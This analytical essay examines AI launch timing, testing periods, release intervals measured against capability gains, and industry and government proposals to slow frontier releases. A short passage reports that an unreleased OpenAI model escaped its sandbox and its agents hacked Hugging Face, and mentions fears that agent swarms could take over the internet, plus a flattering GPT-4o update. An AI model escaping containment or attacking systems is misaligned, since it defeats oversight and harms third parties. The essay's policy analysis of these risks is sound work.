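Going from six months to one week is a cut of about 96%. Competition cut the time that structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study spent or planned to spend by 11% to 34%. AI companies may face far stronger pressure than biologists, but the two testing figures probably also measure different things. GPT-4o had ten weeks of testing before launch if work on early versions counts, but one week if only the final sweep does. If GPT-4's six months included early versions and o3's few days covered only the last version, the real drop was smaller. The testers' complaint about thoroughness applies whichever way the time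 is counted.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework but didn't say how many days testers get. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the update for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular use. The update also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers, so a dispute like the one over GPT-4o could no longer block a launch under those rules.

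The Financial Times' sources blamed shortened testing on competition with Google, Meta and xAI in general, not on any particular event. That supports the view that companies set their schedules in response to rivals, but it weakens the idea that they cut testing to upstage a rival's event. If a few days of testing is normal, a company can launch the day before a rival's conference without cutting testing further.

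A company may also rush a launch for reasons other than a rival's event. According to Kahn and colleagues, many OpenAI staff thought the o1 reasoning model wasn't ready when it came out in September 2024, and some thought it wasn't safe enough. One source said Altman pushed for a quick release largely to impress investors in a funding round. The team that refines a model's behaviour after training was still working on o1 weeks after the launch. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee disagreed and said the release had shown rigorous evaluation.

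### Testing periods in 2026

The clearest dates from 2026 come from SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks. It had the model for 18 days before delivering its final report, and OpenAI launched the model four days later. Eighteen days is two to three times as long as GPT-4o's final tests took, but the figure covers one outside organisation and one kind of risk, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had. Still, SecureBio delivered its results before the launch, while METR's and Apollo's results for GPT-4o came after that model had launched.

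SecureBio's timeline also shows that a short testing period does the most harm by leaving too little time to fix problems and retest. SecureBio reported a serious weakness on the fourth day, so a one-week test would have caught it. But OpenAI didn't supply updated versions until the eleventh day, and SecureBio needed another week to finish its assessment. If testing had lasted only seven days, as it did for GPT-4o, OpenAI would have known about the weakness but had no repaired model to launch. It would have had to release an earlier version, rely on its separate biological filters or delay the launch, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

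Timelines as detailed as SecureBio's seem to be rare for other developers, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic and Google give their testers more time than OpenAI does. Meta, for example, held back the top reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.3 in September for more safety testing but didn't say how long the testing would take.

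## What sets the interval between releases

A company that releases a new flagship model every ten weeks has less time to test each one than a company that releases twice a year. If rivalry shortens the interval between a company's releases, it affects every model the company makes, rather than just one that launches a week early. Release intervals may therefore be better evidence of racing than launch dates.

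### Mollick's claim and the count that tested it

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, reasoned in a June 2026 post that if AI can help to improve itself even a little, releases of models and products should become more and more frequent (Mollick, 2026). He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other companies.

SwiftAlerts tested the claim a day later using its count of major releases, which was also the source of the earlier estimate of chance coincidences. It counted publicly available releases that were either flagship models or major new versions. It left out point releases so that companies couldn't look faster by inflating version numbers. The table splits the totals into the year to June 2026 and the two and a half years before that.

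| Company | Releases before the final year | Yearly rate | Releases in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 2.8 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Google | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Meta | 7 | 2.8 | 0 |

SwiftAlerts agreed with Mollick that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up and the other three companies weren't. But on these figures, Google's release rate rose 2.5-fold, slightly more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. SwiftAlerts discounted Google's increase as a late effort to catch up, because most of it came in the last quarter.

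The release counts are also small. A company with a constant pace would still, by chance, make at least six of its 13 releases in the final year about 14% of the time. The equivalent figures are 18% for OpenAI and 17% for Google, so none of the three increases is convincing by itself.

The definition is also a problem. SwiftAlerts counted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look a lot like point releases, but counted no Meta releases after April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta then released three updates to Muse Spark between 9 July and 2 September, about four weeks apart. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, was writing that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". Even if only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster in June, other companies now are too.

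Counting only models that are clearly better is one way to avoid arguments about version numbers. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026) reports that Mollick did this in May with a timeline of models that gained at least three points on Artificial Analysis's index. The timeline also showed Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a stricter count, including only models that set a new benchmark record. It reports that the average gap between these models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, but then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

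SwiftAlerts acknowledged that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could also shorten the interval between releases. To separate these causes, we need to know how much each release improved on the last.

### What each explanation predicts

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

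A simple model shows how the interval and the gain per release are connected. Suppose each release costs a company a fixed amount *F* for testing, publicity and helping customers switch. Research adds *r* points a day, and every point that the company has achieved but not released costs it *k* a day in lost business. Releasing every *d* days costs *F*/*d* a day in release work and, on average, *krd*/2 in lost business. The total is lowest when

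*d* = √(2*F* / *kr*)

and each release then brings a gain of *r* × *d* points. The next table uses invented costs, with *F* at $100 million and *k* at $1 million, and Epoch AI's 14 points a year for *r*.

| What changes | Best interval | Gain per release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 days | 2.8 points |
| Rivals make delay twice as costly | 51 days | 2.0 points |
| Research goes twice as fast | 51 days | 3.9 points |
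| Each release costs half as much | 51 days | 2.0 points |
| Research goes twice as fast and releases cost half as much | 36 days | 2.8 points |

Rivalry and faster research can shorten the interval between releases by the same amount, but rivalry makes the improvement from one release to the next smaller, while faster research makes it larger. AI tools that speed up both the research and the release work could leave the size of the improvement unchanged. Cheaper releases also lead to smaller improvements, so smaller improvements alone don't prove rivalry.

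Delaying a release is probably expensive. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that business customers said they were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that a company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

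Price competition should encourage companies to release more small, cheap models alongside their flagships, even if flagship releases don't speed up.

### GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 and scored 2.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1 and scored 3.7 points higher. The gain per 30 days was 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 3.8 for GPT-5.2, so progress seems to have become almost five times as fast.

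The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is probably real, since Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two scores don't overlap. But GPT-5.1 had scored 0.4 points below GPT-5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score rose 3.3 points in 126 days, or 0.8 points per 30 days, which is the same pace as before.

The interval was short mainly because OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with no measurable gain. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was of normal size. GPT-5.1 may have improved in ways that benchmarks miss, such as its tone. The code red had a much smaller effect on the interval. If it brought GPT-5.2 forward by four to eight days, the interval would otherwise have been 33 to 37 days, still far shorter than 113.

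### Intervals and gains in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the same measure for the main models of three companies, excluding OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions. Each series starts from the previous model in the same line.

| Line | Release | Days since the last | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | 120 | +4.4 |
| | GPT-5, August 2025 | 113 | +2.9 |
| | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 97 | −0.4 |
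| | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 29 | +3.7 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 56 | +2.9 |
| | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 28 | +0.3 |
| | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 49 | +2.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 77 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 75 | +1.4 |
| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 111 | +5.5 |
| | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 73 | +5.0 |
| | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 70 | +1.0 |
| | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 42 | +1.8 |
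| | Opus 5, July 2026 | 57 | +3.9 |
| Gemini Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 166 | +7.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 93 | +1.6 |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 153 | +2.7 |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 63 | −0.3 |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 23 | +3.0 |

OpenAI's average interval fell from 90 days in 2025 to 53 in the first seven months of 2026, a drop of 42%. Its average gain per release fell from 2.7 points to 1.9, or 27%. The gain should have fallen as much as the interval if research had continued at the same pace, and stayed the same or grown if faster research alone had shortened the interval. The actual drop was between the two, which suggests that OpenAI both progressed somewhat faster and divided its progress into smaller releases.

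Anthropic's figures are less stable. Between 2025 and 2026, the average interval for Opus fell by 35% and the average gain by 16%, which looks like faster research. But moving Opus 4.6 from the later group to the earlier one leaves the fall in the interval at 35% and increases the fall in the gain to 45%, which looks like rivalry. Because moving one model reverses the result, the Opus series is too short to show which explanation is right. Many of the individual gains are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is often two points or more in each direction.

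The best score from any company is a steadier guide to progress. Epoch AI found that a straight line fits this score well from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI's interval between releases shrank by two-fifths during that period, but the score's trend shows no obvious bend. Faster research clearly explains an earlier change, since the best score had been rising by only 6 points a year before the first reasoning models. It explains less of the faster release cadence in early 2026.

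This evidence leaves out GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models, which could have gained more, because Epoch AI took the data on 1 September 2026. Points may also get harder to earn as scores rise. If so, companies would need faster research to keep gaining them at the same rate.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster, because each improvement appears in the data sooner. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrected for this by drawing a smooth path between record-setting models instead of a series of steps. It still found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, although those three mostly covered programming and mathematics.

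### Whether a close competitor shortens the interval

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, longer than any model since. Epoch AI calculated that the next 17 leaders lasted a median of about seven weeks. While GPT-4 had no close competitor, OpenAI released updates called GPT-4 Turbo but took 426 days to release GPT-4o, which scored only 2.6 points higher. This fits the view that companies take longer to release models when nobody is close behind, though research was also slower then.

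Google's Gemini 3 is a better test of the rivalry explanation because it took the top score from OpenAI in November 2025. OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 110 days over the three previous intervals to 53 days over the seven from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the timing of that drop fits the explanation.

But Google had also taken the lead in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released o3 about three weeks later, but its next flagship came 113 days after o3, and the one after that came 97 days later. Losing the lead doesn't reliably speed up a company's releases, and the more frequent launches after Gemini 3 may have had another cause, such as coding agents, which Willison (2026) says took off inside OpenAI in 2026.

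The timing of Google's own flagship is even harder to explain by rivalry. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but it still wasn't out in early September, more than six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google was under plenty of pressure. Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Meta's chief AI officer had just mocked Google in public with the words "gemini who?" Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had rejected candidates for the new model because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its cheaper line. Rivalry may have made Google want to release sooner, but it also raised the standard that a new flagship had to meet.

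### Cheap models come faster

While Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, Google released four Flash models in 106 days. Shao's explanation is that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different improvements at once, whereas experiments on Pro take up more of a limited supply of chips. Outside developers' use of Google's models was also growing, from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter.

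Many customers don't want the best model. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, 84% of tokens go to models below the state of the art, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The six most popular of these offer about 77% of the performance of leading models at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

Google's releases fit the price explanation. Flash models made up seven of the 12 Gemini releases on Epoch AI's list in 2025 and five of the six in 2026 up to mid-August. OpenAI's releases don't show the same shift. Smaller or faster versions made up eight of its 17 releases in 2025 and five of 11 in 2026, so the pace of its flagship releases increased about as much as that of its cheaper models.

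Cheap models aren't always getting cheaper. Artificial Analysis reported that Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, up from $0.25 and $1.50 for its predecessor. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same token prices as Gemini 3.7 Flash but costs about 40% more per task because it does more work. The Gemini 4 range is a clearer case of price competition. Google's launch slide, which Willison reproduced, shows Gemini 4 Neon scoring one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index at three-quarters of the price per token.

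Rivalry also affects release intervals at the cheap end of the market. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interpreted Google's move to monthly releases in July 2026 as an attempt to match its competitors' pace. If so, Google responded to rivals by speeding up releases of the models it could improve quickly, which were not its most capable ones.

### AI tools and the pace of development

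Mollick attributed faster releases to AI helping to build its own successors. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI's use Codex in the same way. SwiftAlerts pointed out that each model is fixed once released, and the company uses it to build the next one. Google made a stronger claim about Gemini 3.8 Flash, saying that AI agents had repeatedly tested and refined the models themselves.

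Release intervals are hard to predict from recursive self-improvement, as an early forecast shows. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (February 2026) noted that OpenAI had produced a much stronger Codex model in less than two months. It suggested that OpenAI could manage four major updates a year, and that by the third, the next might take only a month. OpenAI released six flagships by mid-November, counting that Codex model, so the forecast of four was too low. But the intervals between them were 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, so they didn't settle at a month.

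Safety work accounts for some of this. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, the last interval would have been 28 to 58 days instead of 75. Faster tools don't necessarily shorten the interval between releases, because people still have to test the model and decide whether it is safe to release.

The size of the effect on research is disputed. METR (2026) called the link between better models and faster improvement in methods the most uncertain part of its analysis, but couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that shortages of data and computing power impede such an acceleration. The same article quotes Mollick, who sees both "some marketing" and sincere beliefs in Anthropic's account of its own gains. Google's trouble with its flagship supports Barnett's point about computing power.

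### Models the public can't use

These intervals are between public releases, and a company's best model may not be public. A company with a much better model in reserve can choose how often to release improvements, so its release schedule is weaker evidence of how fast its research is progressing.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that the mathematics model would stay unreleased for months.

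Anthropic provides the clearest example from 2026. It released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and 12 days later it released Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points higher. At the usual pace, the best score takes about four months to rise that far. Anthropic can't have done four months of research in 12 days, so it must have had something close to Fable 5 when it released Opus 4.8. It had also given a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 43% on a test of research mathematics, compared with 34% for Opus 4.8, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

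The mid-2026 forum essay *Model access for third-parties* estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. At 14 points a year, that lag equals 3.5 to 7 points, or roughly two to four average OpenAI releases from early 2026. A company with that much unreleased progress could keep releasing at the same pace for months even if its research stopped.

The estimate is one person's forecast, and most of the documented delays are shorter. Nvidia staff tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, and customers did the same with GPT-5.2. A company may also hold back an internal model because it is too expensive to run for millions of people, too unpolished to sell or too dangerous to release.

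Governments can also lengthen the interval. In June 2026, government interventions temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 (Mollick, 2026, *The twilight of the chatbots*). This probably contributed to OpenAI's 77-day interval before GPT-5.6 Sol, its longest of the year up to then. *Model access for third-parties* reported that at the end of June the public couldn't buy the most powerful models at any price, and gave perhaps a 10% chance that companies would never again offer a new generation of models to everyone. By September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the general public.

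## What launch timing implies for slowing releases

A government can keep a finished model from customers, as happened in June 2026, while its developer continues working on the next one. Somebody could therefore want slower releases without wanting slower research. Whether slower releases would make anyone safer depends on why companies release when they do.

### When one company waits and when both do

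If rivalry determines when companies release models, delaying a release costs a company a lot when it waits alone but little when its rivals wait too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alder and Birch each have a nearly finished model, and each can either release it now or spend four more weeks testing and repairing it. The repairs are worth $10 million to each company that makes them, and the four-week delay costs that company $5 million in sales. If one company releases while the other waits, it takes $30 million of business from the other.

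| Invented payoffs in $ millions (Alder, Birch) | Birch releases now | Birch waits four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Alder releases now | 0, 0 | +30, −25 |
| Alder waits four weeks | −25, +30 | +5, +5 |

Alder does better by releasing, whatever Birch does. If Birch waits, releasing earns Alder 30 instead of 5, and if Birch releases, Alder gets 0 by releasing too instead of losing 25. Birch faces the same choice, so both release and earn 0, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July.

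A rule that fines either company more than $25 million for releasing early makes waiting the better choice for each, whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only half of the early releases, the fine has to be above $50 million.

The companies might not want a rule that makes them both wait. If most of the harm from a fault falls on other people, the repairs may be worth only $2 million to each company, and each would be $3 million worse off if both waited. They wouldn't agree to wait, but a law requiring it would still cost them little and put neither ahead.

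A company that delays a release alone doesn't always lose as much as the table shows. OpenAI delayed two flagship models on its own in 2026 and stayed in business. But those delays followed embarrassing safety failures, which probably made releasing on time less attractive than usual.

### When the models are already finished

If rivalry affects only the day of a launch, a compulsory four-week delay achieves almost nothing. In that case, both companies have finished their tests and are choosing between a Tuesday and a Thursday, so the delay moves the same contest to the following month. Customers wait longer for a model that is no safer, unless the companies use the time for tests they hadn't planned.

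If shared calendars and chance explain most of the clustering, delaying releases would move the clusters along with them. There could still be good reasons to slow releases, but they would have to come from evidence about testing or harm rather than from launch dates.

A regulator who doesn't know which explanation is right could set a minimum testing period instead of a delay. Only companies that had tested for less than the minimum would then have to wait. If a four-week minimum had applied from the start of the final round of tests for catastrophic risks, GPT-4o would have come out about three weeks later than it did, well after Google I/O.

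How long a four-week minimum would delay a launch depends heavily on when the count starts. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch, so counting from then would have delayed the model by six days, to 23 November. Counting from 6 November, when OpenAI supplied the versions it was considering launching, would have delayed it by 17 days. Restarting the count for every changed version would also give companies a reason not to make late repairs.

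A delay that ends on the same date for every company could make racing worse. If a government told all companies to hold their models until 1 October, each would know that its rivals might launch that morning, and under the pre-emption rule that is when a company has the most reason to release whatever it has. Timing the delay separately for each model avoids this.

If research continues at the same speed, releasing less often also makes each release a bigger step. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a company that releases every 10 weeks improves by about 2.7 points each time, and one that releases every 20 weeks improves by about 5.4. The public and the people who defend computer systems would have more time to prepare for each release, but each would bring a larger change, and the company's staff would be using the stronger model in the meantime.

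### Lost revenue and lost feedback

Companies can object that releases pay for research. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). At that annual rate, Anthropic takes in about $5 billion every four weeks.

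A four-week delay would cost far less than that, because customers would keep paying for the models they already use. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $500 million, or less than 1% of a year's revenue. Five such delays in a year would cost just under 4%. A company could notice that loss, but it would probably not have to cut much research.

The larger danger is that customers leave, which can happen quickly. About two weeks after its launch, GPT-6 Astra accounted for roughly 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company that handles corporate expenses, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors told Reuters they weren't worried, since large companies take a long time to change suppliers. If those investors were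 wrong, the risk of losing customers is a reason to make a delay binding on every company, because customers can't switch to a rival's new model if it is delayed too.

The other objection is that users find faults that testers miss, as happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. If 1,000 testers hold 20 conversations each, they have only an 18% chance of seeing it, but it would appear within hours on a service with millions of users. Waiting to release a model does delay the discovery of such faults.

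A company can get most of this feedback from a large preview. If 100,000 early users each had 20 conversations, the fault would turn up about 20 times. The companies already run previews, so a rule on release dates would have to specify how many people can use a model before it counts as released. A preview for 100,000 customers also wins business, and a company under pressure would be tempted to call its launch a preview.

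### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a joint slowdown. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming growth in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Altman, who had usually favoured going faster, said on a podcast that pacing development might be necessary so that society could adapt.

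On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The essay gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

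Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay set out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
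2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm that the company has done so, and that it doesn't mean halting training.

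*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access too. Elon Musk, whose company rents a lot of data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because AI safety concerns made it a bad time.

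Slower releases would do little about either of Amodei's two worries. AI systems help build their successors inside the companies before any customer sees the result, and the model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox was unreleased. Addressing these worries would require slowing or supervising training and internal use. Release dates matter more for misuse by customers and for faults that would harm only the public.

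Critics doubted Amodei's motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share and investors' money would lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing its own stock listing. The payoff table partly supports this criticism, because a joint delay leaves each company's standing roughly where it was, which suits whoever is ahead. But it wasn't clear that month who was ahead, given how fast Astra was selling.

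### Three new models on 22 September

On Friday 18 September, six days after the essay, Reuters cited three sources in reporting that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra. One person said that Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its next model as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment. *从“减速”到“加油”！* (潘, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, presented this as Anthropic releasing a model ahead of schedule. That would be a pull-forward, but the Reuters report doesn't mention a planned date or a change to one.

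On Tuesday 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of it. They were the first models from either company since the calls for a slowdown. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) took the timing as a sign of heated rivalry.

Reuters' sources didn't name the model Anthropic was considering, but Opus 5.5 was the next one to come out. If they meant Opus 5.5, the reported motive for its release was to answer a launch 19 days earlier. The shared launch day still ranks as a coincidence on the ladder of evidence, because nothing indicates that either company knew the other's date, and both often launch on Tuesdays.

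The companies presented the new models mainly as cheaper ways to do everyday work. OpenAI described its pair as offshoots of Astra and priced them 50% below a promotional offer on GPT-5.6. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. If customers could already buy the same ability, the release added little to what a malicious user could do. Nolan judged that none of the three was a frontier model, meaning a major step up in capabilities.

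That description is Nolan's. Anthropic made a bigger claim, calling Opus 5.5 "a major step up from Opus 5" and the new leading model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, called it a frontier model outright. If a rule slowed only frontier releases, the companies would argue over whether each model like this one counted as frontier.

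A lower price can also matter for safety. Franzen put the price of Opus 5.5 at 60% below Fable 5.1's, so someone with the same budget could buy two and a half times as many tokens and run a much bigger swarm of agents.

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 was its first release since Amodei's essay and defended the release on safety grounds. According to Nolan, the company said the model had gone through Anthropic's most rigorous alignment testing so far. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. It scored better than any other Claude model on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated situations, and it came with the safeguards Anthropic had developed for its most capable models. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, though it said the tests still had limits.

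The release was consistent with pacing by Amodei's definition, since outsiders had checked the model first. Anthropic didn't say how long that took or whether it would have taken longer without Astra, so it's unclear whether rivalry shortened the testing.

The releases are some evidence that public statements alone don't slow releases, as the payoff table predicts. They aren't good evidence that Amodei or Altman was insincere, because in the table even a company that sincerely prefers both to wait will release if nothing holds the other back.

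### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take into account what their rivals do. A 2025 clause in OpenAI's rules allows it to adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release, under certain conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

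The last condition limits the damage. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could drop to just above 4 but no lower. If the rival had the same clause, OpenAI's drop wouldn't allow it to weaken its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be better. The two companies wouldn't drag each other down to 0, but the least careful company would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

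Anthropic also made its rules depend more on rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its policy had been to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever other companies did. The law and national security site Lawfare quotes a market-leading company, apparently Anthropic, as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but says Anthropic would still stop on its own if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

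Conditional promises can solve the prisoner's dilemma in principle. If Alder and Birch each promise to wait whenever the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, neither can gain the $30 million by releasing alone. Either both wait or both release, and both companies prefer the first outcome. But "we expect that we would" is weaker than a promise, and if each company waits for the other to slow down first, the slowdown may never start.

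Rivals also have to be able to check that a delay is real. Outsiders rarely know the planned date, so a company could announce a four-week delay without moving its launch. Embedded evaluators could solve this if they saw the internal schedule and the test plan. Embedding evaluators may be the most useful part of Amodei's proposal for release timing, although Amodei suggested it for safety in general.

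Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, and a writer in Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of this problem. The writer also argues that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, even where it might be legal.

The antitrust concern is substantive because a joint delay can cost customers money. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war in September, according to Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp whom Nolan quotes. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, so a joint delay of four weeks would have kept customers paying the old price for that much longer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If a government imposed the delay, the companies wouldn't need to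 make a deal with each other.

The US government chose a milder measure. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Breaking it would damage a company's reputation, which in the payoff table acts like a fine of unknown size. For Alder to wait, that damage would have to be equivalent to a fine of more than $25 million.

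Amodei called the accord only a start. In the November essay, he proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also admitted to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

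### Companies or countries

In every pair of launches in the table of documented cases, both companies are American. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) traces a race towards more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. Earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

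DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and American companies launched several models in the following weeks. This timing makes the Chinese cases look at first like evidence of a contest between states, and a reader who expects governments to signal each other could easily take the R1 release date as a signal.

But 20 January was also nine days before Lunar New Year, when most of China stops work for at least a week. A company that hadn't launched by the start of the holiday would have had to launch during it or wait until February. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, though it had no obvious reason to share attention with DeepSeek.

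Alibaba then released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and said it outperformed DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. That is a strange day to launch a business product, because customers' staff are at home. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's sudden fame had put pressure on Alibaba, which would make this a case of one Chinese company responding to another.

The pattern returned in 2026, when Lunar New Year fell on 17 February. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February. The holiday gives Chinese companies a common deadline, which fits the shared-calendar explanation. It also gives millions of people time to try a new app, so each company has a reason to release before its domestic rivals. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these two motives, but neither involves the United States.

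None of these launches shows evidence that a government chose or moved the date. Such evidence might be an official instruction, or a series of launches timed to summits and new export controls instead of holidays. Chinese companies do affect American ones, but by competing for customers. Investors told Reuters that cheap open models could be a bigger challenge to Anthropic than Astra was.

The lack of evidence in launch dates is only a weak reason to doubt that the two states are competing. A government that wanted better AI for its army or spies wouldn't need a public launch, and would probably prefer to avoid one. Competition between states is more likely to show up in spending, secrecy and the chip trade.

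A delay rule that covered only American companies would reach all the rivals in the documented pairs, and if it applied only to releases, American research could continue. But it would not cover companies abroad. Suppose a third company, Cedar, is outside the rule and takes $4 million of business from each of Alder and Birch while they wait. Waiting together is then worth $1 million to each of them instead of $5 million. If Cedar could take more than $5 million from each, both would do better without the rule.

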